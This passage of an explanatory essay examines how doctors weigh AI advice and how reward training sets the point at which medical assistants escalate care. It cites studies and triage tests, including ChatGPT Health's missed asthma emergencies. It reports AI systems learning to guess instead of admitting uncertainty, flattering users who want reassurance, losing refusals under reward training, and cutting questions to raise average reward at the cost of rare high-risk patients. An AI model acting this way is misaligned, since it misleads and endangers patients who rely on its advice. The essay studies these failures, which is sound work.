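Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read every case under all four conditions,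 with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the case.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of its probabilities and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86%.

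Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing these made them more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

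Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own judgement, when the correct weight for each was 1. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so evidence that should have quadrupled the odds of disease raised them by only about 43%. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

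An uncertain AI score can make a doctor more worried than the evidence justifies. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 30%. If it has found nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's score as new evidence revises upwards, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 40%. In the experiment, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

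The researchers rejected fear of lawsuits as an explanation for this, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. Fear of lawsuits might have explained it if radiologists had been willing to raise their estimates after seeing the AI's but reluctant to lower them.

They conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Even if misses are very harmful, their calculation for one common abnormality assigns only 51% of cases to a radiologist, who in most of those doesn't see the AI's advice. However, they count a missed abnormality as twice as bad as a false alarm, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own choices. That corresponds to a cut-off of 33%, so the division of work might be quite different for a disease with a 4% cut-off. Better training might also change the result,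 since the AI's help would have been valuable if the radiologists had reasoned correctly.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists first read the X-rays without AI. In the other three sessions, they saw what they believed were AI results, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for 12 cases.

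When the supposed AI wrongly cleared a patient, the radiologists missed 21% to 33% of these cases, compared with about 3% without it. When it wrongly flagged a patient, they recommended an unnecessary scan in 81% to 86% of cases, compared with 51% without it. They recommended slightly more of these scans when the researchers told them the AI's results would be kept on file than when they expected the results to be deleted. This was a pilot study with only six radiologists and 12 altered cases. The high rate of unnecessary scans without AI also suggests that the altered X-rays were hard to read, and doctors may rely more on advice in such cases.

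These results are compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. Someone who moves only partway towards an AI's answer gains too little when the AI is right and still loses accuracy when it is wrong.

Trials of language models have found that doctors both underuse good advice and follow bad advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access failed to use much of what it could offer. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors advice from a language model and, for one group, inserted errors into the advice on half of the cases. That group scored about 14 percentage points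 lower than the group with error-free advice, although all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

In a 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, a language-model assistant reviewed clinicians' notes in the background and used green, yellow and red signals to show how serious a possible problem was. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of them found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, which could mean that many of the errors were minor or that the study was too small to detect a benefit.

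### Why a cautious recommendation is hard to refuse

A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert may face harder questions than one who makes the same mistake without an alert. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a theoretical model of this problem, in which the decision-maker learns from the tool's recommendation but suffers an extra loss from any error made by going against it.

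Suppose that in the chest-pain example ($B = 24$, $H = 1$) the tool recommends a work-up, and the doctor would suffer an extra loss $\Delta$ from sending home a patient who turns out to be sick. The doctor's cut-off is then

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B+\Delta}$$

If $\Delta$ is also 24, the cut-off falls from 4% to 1/49, or about 2%. A doctor who still puts the risk at 3% after considering the alert should send the patient home, but will order the work-up. The extra loss resembles regret, but it depends on the tool's recommendation as well as on how the rejected option would have turned out.

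The model can also include an extra loss when a doctor orders a needless work-up after the tool has recommended waiting. McLaughlin and Spiess show that both extra losses can come from loss aversion, in which people treat the recommended action as a reference point and give more weight to doing worse than it than to doing better. If losses count double, the extra loss is 24 units for a miss and 1 unit for a needless work-up. The cut-off is then about 2% when the tool recommends a work-up and 2/26, or 7.7%, when it recommends waiting. A doctor who puts the risk between those cut-offs will do whatever the tool recommends.

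Clinicians probably face more pressure to order a test than to skip one. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but a missed heart attack after an AI alert may lead to a lawsuit.

Under this pressure, doctors fail to use what they know about the patient. Suppose a tool recommends a work-up for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. After examining them, a doctor can tell that 600 have a risk of 2.5% and 400 have a risk of 8.75%. With the ordinary 4% cut-off, the doctor works up only the second group, missing 15 cases and doing 365 needless work-ups, a total loss of 725 units. With the 2% cut-off, the doctor works up everyone and the loss is 950 units. If the doctor could have reached the same estimates without the tool, the patients would have been better off without it.

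McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that a tool should make a recommendation less often if doctors find it hard to reject, which affects where designers set the cut-off. They also propose that the tool give no recommendation, or withhold its score, when its prediction is uncertain. Doctors would lose some information but could use their own judgement without the extra pressure. Agarwal and colleagues' results partly support this proposal. They found that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, though they attribute the harm to mistakes in weighing evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that doctors interpret a missing score correctly, but a busy doctor might take it as reassurance.

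McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure to follow a cautious recommendation can improve decisions if the doctor's own losses differ from the designer's. For example, a doctor who counts a miss as only 11.5 times as bad as a needless work-up has a cut-off of 8%. An extra loss of 12.5 units for a miss after overriding the tool would lower the cut-off to 4%. They offer no new data on how large the extra loss is.

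### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the extra loss is real. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in the brain. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found and whether jurors knew its error rate.

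| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleeding, and jurors knew how often its all-clear results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleeding every time, but jurors judged the mistake more harshly when the AI had found the bleeding. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right. He reports that jurors who knew the AI made errors were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. Publishing a tool's error rates could therefore make it easier for doctors to override the tool, as long as courts allow juries to hear those rates.

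The legal risk of ignoring an AI warning may have a fairly small effect on a doctor's cut-off. In the earlier example of defensive medicine, a doctor who expected an average of 12 units of legal harm from a miss had a cut-off of 2.7%. If that harm grows in proportion to the share of jurors who side with the patient, an ignored AI warning raises it to about 16 units and lowers the cut-off to 2.4%. The change would be larger if a warning on file also made patients more likely to sue or insurers more likely to settle.

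Following AI advice can also protect a doctor who departs from standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment from 2021. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy, and rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings among 1,202 American adults were as follows.

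| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating of either dose by 0.42 points, while following standard care raised it by 0.29. The researchers also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI advised standard care, these doctors likewise rated a colleague lower for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. Participants rated a single written case, so real trials with opposing experts may turn out differently.

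Changing how doctors work with the AI may reduce the penalty for disagreeing with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors, again about missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result. Reading the scan twice adds to the radiologist's work, however, and in this case the radiologist still missed the bleeding.

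## How reward training sets the point at which an assistant escalates

A doctor can override an alert, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home usually has nobody to check the advice, so the assistant's own cut-off matters more. An assistant built on a language model has no setting where a designer can enter a cut-off of 4%. The model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually apply reward training. The model writes answers, and a human rater, a learned grader or an automatic check scores them. An algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the scores imply a cut-off even if nobody intended one.

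### From scores to a cut-off

Suppose raters mark advice on chest pain from 0 to 10, knowing how each case turned out.

| Advice | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 8 |
| Go to hospital | 10 | 6 |

Training favours the advice with the higher average mark. Sending a sick patient to hospital earns 10 points more than leaving them at home, and sending a healthy one earns 2 points less. The assistant is therefore trained to send patients to hospital when their chance of dangerous disease is above 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. It tells a patient with a 10% chance to stay at home, although the losses in the running example put the cut-off at 4%. No rater chose 17%, and it would probably surprise most of them.

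The scale is part of the problem because raters can take off at most 10 points for a miss. For a miss to count 24 times as much as a needless hospital visit, they must take off only about 0.4 points for the visit. If they take off a full point, the cut-off for escalating can't be lower than 1/11, or 9%.

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking them to score each one. For a hundred patients with a 3% risk, raters who knew the outcomes would prefer "stay at home" 97 times and "go to hospital" three times. Simply choosing between two answers doesn't let them record that those three cases matter 24 times as much.

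Raters often see only the conversation and never learn what happened to the patient, so their marks depend on how urgent they thought the case was. If the raters are doctors, the model learns something close to their cut-off for escalating, including any part of it that comes from regret or fear of lawsuits.

### Grading only whether the answer was right

Automatic graders often compare an answer with a known result. Suppose the grader scores only whether the model correctly says if disease was present, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the patient with a 3% chance of disease, "no disease" earns 0.97 points on average and "disease" earns 0.03. If the model's advice follows its diagnosis, the model learns to tell this patient to wait.

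Given the example's losses, waiting is also the better choice for this patient. But the grader rewards only accuracy, so it teaches the assistant to recommend waiting whenever the chance of disease is below 50%. It would teach the same answer for this patient even if a miss were 2,400 times as bad as a needless work-up, and it also teaches waiting for patients with a 10% or 40% chance of disease, who should get the work-up.

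A model can answer "probably nothing serious, but get it checked today". A grader that marks only the diagnosis doesn't reward or punish the advice to get checked, so the effect of training on advice depends on how what the model learns from diagnostic questions carries over to conversations with patients.

A related problem arises when the honest answer is "I can't tell". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, admitting ignorance is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined grade this way. They argue that models learn to guess because developers tune them to do well on such tests. Escalation is often a version of "I don't know", since the adviser can't rule out disease from a description and wants somebody to run a test.

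They propose stating a confidence target, $t$, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. With a target of 96%, a wrong answer loses 24 points. For the patient with a 3% chance of disease, "no disease" earns an average of 0.97 − 0.03 × 24 = 0.25 points, so the model should say it. At 5% it would lose an average of 0.25 points, so "I don't know, get tested" is better. The two answers score the same at 4%, so the target reproduces the 4% cut-off.

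The match is incomplete because a wrong "disease" answer would also lose 24 points, even though a needless work-up harms the patient by only 1 unit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't account for how serious each error is. They consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests because harm varies with the application and the user. That objection is weaker for a developer training a model for one medical service.

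### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a confidence, $q$, and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

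A logarithmic penalty can make a model score higher by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty is bounded, so the same 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, which is more than the absurd answer earns.

In their main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with some of the relevant evidence removed. Right-or-wrong training and the new reward gave almost the same accuracy, 63.0% and 62.1%. But the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 37 percentage points with right-or-wrong training and 3 with the new reward. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 40 points before any reward training, 46 after right-or-wrong training and 21 with the new reward.

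For the patient with a 3% chance of disease, the model still outputs "no disease", but now it should also report 97% confidence. A doctor, a patient or a separate rule can then compare the 3% with the cut-off that follows from the losses. This reward does not set that cut-off, whereas right-or-wrong grading sets it at 50%.

This reward does least to correct mistakes at low probabilities, where rare, serious diseases fall. For this patient, reporting an honest 97% earns 0.9409 on average, while claiming 100% certainty earns 0.9400. A model that rounds every small risk down to zero therefore loses only 0.0009 points for this patient and 0.0025 for a patient with a 5% risk, whom it would wrongly send home. Good calibration on average is thus poor evidence of good calibration near a 4% cut-off.

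Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model whose developer says its reward training aims for calibrated decisions. Jev's probabilities had the lowest Brier error of the five models tested. But when it had to choose between three levels of care and asking for more information, it asked at only 3 of the 37 points where the patient had not given enough information. Adding a separate question about whether the information was sufficient raised that to 36, but also led to 54 unnecessary requests at the other 98 points.

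### Raters who prefer reassurance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could develop if raters, or users clicking a thumbs-up button, favor agreeable answers. Its effect on escalation depends on the user. A sycophantic assistant would show too little urgency to someone who writes "it's just heartburn, isn't it?" and too much to someone convinced that they are having a heart attack. Users probably want reassurance more often, since few people want to go to an emergency department, but this is a guess.

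Evidence on how reward training affects escalation is indirect. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. This would discourage an assistant from saying "I can't rule out something serious", but not from saying "go to the emergency department now", which is as confident as any reassurance.

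*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI counsellor for motivational interviewing, a method of helping reluctant people change their behaviour. After training on pairs of answers in which the rejected answer was confrontational, the counsellor beat the untrained model on attunement to the client in 61% of comparisons, but on persistence towards the goal in only 40%. Training on pairs in which the rejected answer gave in to the client did not clearly change either quality. Instructing the untrained model to avoid confrontation improved attunement without a clear loss of persistence.

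An assistant needs that kind of persistence when it must tell a reluctant patient a second time to go to hospital. But a counselling session about changing habits is very different from triage, and the counsellor didn't have to judge urgency.

### Penalties for warnings and for misses

Developers may also penalise caution directly, because users complain about assistants that answer every question with "see a doctor". If the reward starts with the losses in the running example, subtracting 1 more unit for each needless warning raises the cut-off from 4% to 7.7%.

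Legal exposure should instead lower the cut-off, as it did for the doctor, whose expected 12 units of legal harm from a miss brought it down to 2.7%. A company that added the same 12 units to its penalty for misses, and kept the extra unit for needless warnings, would have a cut-off of 2/38 (5.3%). This argument rests on the analogy with doctors. A company might also respond to legal risk by adding a disclaimer, which harms the company less than annoying users with referrals but doesn't help the patient.

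There is evidence that such penalties work as expected when a developer sets them deliberately. In *CRS-Triage* (2026), a triage model trained on hospital data under-triaged fewer patients and over-triaged more as the training penalty on under-triage rose.

### How HealthBench scores emergency referral

Doctors' rubrics are another source of rewards. The best-known is HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries to test models on 5,000 health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, each conversation has its own list of criteria, worth positive or negative points. A judge model checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

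Emergency referral is the theme of 482 conversations. You et al. report that a majority of physicians agreed on a category for 453 of them: 139 were emergencies, 180 were emergencies only under certain conditions and 134 were not emergencies. In the conditional group, an answer can earn credit by explaining when the user should seek emergency care or by asking for the crucial missing facts. A person at home whose chest pain is hard to judge might well belong in this group, and a good answer would then be "call an ambulance if it spreads to your arm or you become breathless".

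The category is a better basis for training than the final diagnosis because it depends on what the conversation contains. An answer that sends the patient to hospital doesn't lose credit if the tests later turn out normal.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer's strengths can make up for missing an emergency. For example, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely causes, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance would score 15 out of 25, or 60%. If the model is unsure whether to recommend an ambulance, and doing so would make the rest of its answer shorter and less informative, training may favour leaving the recommendation out. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this with a separate flag for safety-critical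 errors, which good marks elsewhere can't cancel.

A rubric also reflects the point at which the doctors behind it would escalate. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to rate 230 of the HealthBench conversations labelled conditional or non-emergency. The physicians broadly agreed on 169, and the published totals imply that they would have sent the patient straight to an emergency department in 49 of these. Part of the difference must come from the question, since the physicians could choose only levels of urgency and the boundaries between them, with no "it depends" category. But a model trained to satisfy the HealthBench doctors could still seem to the emergency physicians to escalate too rarely.

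### The disappearing disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers containing a disclaimer that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

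The fall in disclaimers doesn't show that models have become less cautious, and so less likely to escalate. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician" from their count, so disclaimers could disappear even while referrals increased. An answer that said only "call an ambulance now" would count as lacking a disclaimer, while "I'm an AI, not a doctor, but this sounds like heartburn" would count as having one.

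The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models released in the same year differed widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

The most suggestive figures are for mammograms, where GPT-4o's disclaimer rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. Such a quick drop within one model line looks more like the result of later training or product decisions than of new pretraining. Sharma and colleagues say they can't identify the cause, because developers don't publish how these safety features work.

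### Implicit thresholds in eight models

If training leaves cut-offs that nobody chose, models from different developers should escalate at different points. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured these points for eight models on tasks outside medicine. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. After each prediction, the model either acted on it or passed the decision to a human.

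Passing it on costs the human's time, $c_l$. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, so the model should escalate whenever

$$p < 1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

This threshold applies to the chance of being right, so a higher threshold makes the model escalate more often. When the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for a human check, the model should escalate any prediction that is less than 75% likely to be right. When the penalty for an error is 25 times as large, the threshold is 96%, which corresponds to a 4% cut-off for disease.

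The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each type of case, then varied that accuracy. They used the results to estimate the accuracy at which each model, given no instructions about costs, would escalate half the time.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano: 91% | GPT-5-mini: 53% |

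The two Llama models had escalation thresholds of 92% and above 100%, and the two Mistral models had thresholds of 85% and above 100%. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even for a perfect predictor. Neither model family nor size explains the pattern. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 model.

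DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated the accuracy that each model's behavior implied when it was given no accuracy figure. The implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for particular types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Overconfidence has the same effect as lowering the threshold for escalation. A model that should escalate below 96%, but overstates its chance of being right by 2 points, will act on predictions that are only 94% likely to be right. For chest pain, that would raise the cut-off from 4% to 6%.

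They then tried to correct the behaviour of two models at a cost ratio of 4. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, neither change did much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it too often acted without escalating. With both changes, it could apply the costs to the case.

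Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked answers that read off the accuracy, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then followed the rule almost perfectly, even on the film task, which wasn't in its training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from two of the tasks, it followed the rule only about 84% of the time, and between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. It had learned the arithmetic but made up the missing number, usually 75% to 85%. This is a serious limit for a medical adviser, which rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure for a particular patient.

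The models' thresholds could come from reward training, pretraining text or other fine-tuning. The experiment compared finished models, so it can't separate these sources. The successful fine-tuning relied on imitating written examples and involved no reward.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a triage recommendation, then calculated the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations. This ratio varied between models. It also varied with how much reasoning the same model did, so training alone doesn't determine the cut-off for escalating. Stating a cost ratio in the prompt generally moved the advice in the direction that ratio implied.

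### Before and after reward training

To find out whether reward training causes under-escalation, researchers would need to test the same model on the same borderline cases just before and just after that training. If the model gave the same probabilities both times but less urgent advice after training, reward training would have raised the probability at which it escalates.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) comes closest to studying how reward training affects escalation. Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical model on simulated patients in three tasks: refilling prescriptions, working up acute illness and adjusting doses. The model asked for findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each question, and then chose an action. When the reward depended only on the final result and these penalties, average reward often rose, but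 the model tended to commit too early and failed on some rare, high-risk cases. In one experiment, they first taught the model by example to gather information carefully. Reward training then raised its average score by reducing the number of questions it asked, but its results on high-risk cases got worse.

An average can improve this way because dangerous cases are rare. If 3% of simulated patients are seriously ill, about 61% of training batches of 16 patients contain no such case, and in those batches a shorter interview nearly always earns more reward. The occasional large penalty should correct this in the long run, but training may stop first, or the model may by then no longer be producing careful interviews.

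Murphy and Saenz could reduce the problem by giving credit for questions that narrowed down the patient's condition. This improved results on the acute-illness task in all three training runs. A version that encouraged more exploration did better on high-risk cases at its best point but asked low-risk patients too many questions. The test set for this task had only two high-risk cases, so the figures for such patients are uncertain.

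Reward training produced a similar shift in one medical safety filter, a model that flags content unsafe for a particular patient. *MedGuardBench* (2026) reports that the filter's false alarms fell from 24.6% to 12.9%, while the share of unsafe content it caught fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, that trade is worthwhile only where safe items outnumber unsafe ones by at least about six to one. The effect differed between base models, and a filter doesn't advise patients where to seek care.

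Outside medicine, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reward training could reduce a model's refusals to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals. This supports the account by Kalai and colleagues and suggests that an assistant will recognise when to hand over a case only if its training includes cases where handing over earns the reward. The opinion article *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly criticises a model that failed to ask a patient for missing information, saying that it had the knowledge to ask but "did not have the objective to ask".

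No known test compares a deployed assistant's triage advice before and after reward training. Without one, nobody can say whether reward training causes such assistants to under-escalate, or how much of any under-escalation it explains. Outside researchers can compare the public base and finished versions of some open models. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) did this for 20 decision scenarios unrelated to triage, and found that Llama favoured the option in line with its alignment training in 10 of them before post-training and 19 after. But post-training usually combines reward training with imitation of written examples, so isolating the effect of reward training requires the intermediate versions, which developers seldom release.

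## What triage tests of AI assistants show

Tests of finished assistants can show whether they under-escalate, whatever the cause. In most of these tests, doctors write short patient descriptions, called vignettes, and agree on how urgently each patient needs care. Researchers compare the assistant's advice with that agreed level. If assistants systematically under-escalated borderline cases, they would err more often towards too little urgency than too much on those cases, across different products and ways of asking. The tests so far show some serious misses but no such general pattern.

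### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that began two days later. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether somebody else had commented on the symptoms.

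ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had set the reference levels using published guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted only one level. The results for that half follow.

| Correct advice | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 35% | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
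| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 52% | 48% | – |

The 52% under-triage rate drew the most attention. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That is correct for this sample, but the sample has only four emergency vignettes, based on two scenarios. The scenarios are an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Of the 33 misses, 28 came from the asthma scenario.

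The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In one version, a blood test shows raised carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned this sign in its explanations but usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis scenario, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times when given only the symptoms. When also given blood results that confirmed the diagnosis, it failed to do so 5 times out of 16, and its explanations described some of the other results as reassuring.

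After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook cases: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. They ran these cases more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Across all six scenarios, the tool missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%, compared with 52% for asthma and ketoacidosis alone. It missed 88% of the asthma emergencies, 16% of the ketoacidosis emergencies and none of the other four kinds. Both the 17% and 52% figures depend on which diseases the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The same reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race, gender and circumstances had little effect on the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent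 tests.

Emergency cases alone also cannot show whether an assistant leans toward too much or too little urgency, because no level is more urgent and every error is therefore a miss. A test needs to include patients just below the emergency threshold as well. Among patients who should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health sent 22% to the emergency department. Most of those it sent there had Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face that can look like a stroke. For new chest pain on exertion, the published totals imply that it agreed with the doctors' recommendation of 24 to 48 hours in 30 of 32 responses and was too urgent in the other two.

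In cases that called for home care, ChatGPT Health could err only by being too urgent. It did so in 61 of 64 responses when it had no measurements, and the number fell to 22 when it had them. Some of these responses may have only advised seeing a doctor within weeks, which is a much smaller burden on the patient than a needless trip to hospital.

A separate ChatGPT Health safeguard, a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, was more erratic. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the patient had thought of a method, and the banner appeared all 16 times when the prompt gave only symptoms and history. It never appeared when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which do not indicate whether someone is in danger of suicide. The triage advice was the same in both cases.

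### Borderline cases in the same test

For the other half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels. Of the 480 responses to these borderline cases, 3 fell below the lower accepted level and 15 were above the higher one. This difference is weak evidence against under-escalation because most of the cases allowed errors in only one direction. In 24 of the 30 vignettes, including possible appendicitis and a suspected clot in the leg, the accepted levels were a visit within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, so no answer could be too urgent. Only four vignettes, about blood in the urine and a new daily headache, allowed errors in both directions. ChatGPT Health was too urgent in 15 of those 64 responses and not urgent enough in one.

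The scoring also wouldn't detect a tendency to favor one of the two accepted levels. An assistant would get a perfect score on the possible appendicitis case whether it told every patient to see a doctor within 48 hours or sent them all to hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues report how often the advice was within the accepted range, but their published tables don't give the split between the two levels, which the claim about borderline cases depends on.

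The test does show that advice on borderline cases is easy to sway. Half of the prompts included a remark that could bias the answer, such as a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. In borderline cases, the advice differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one.

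Anchoring made the advice less stable without clearly making it less urgent. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. These include the 8 changes that occurred without any remark, so the figures don't isolate the direction of the remarks' effect. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the remarks had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13%) than without one (18%).

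ChatGPT Health also had to state its confidence in each answer. Its average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, a gap too small for a service to rely on when deciding which cases to send to a person. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were right, though their estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a modest relationship.

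### How the answer format changes the result

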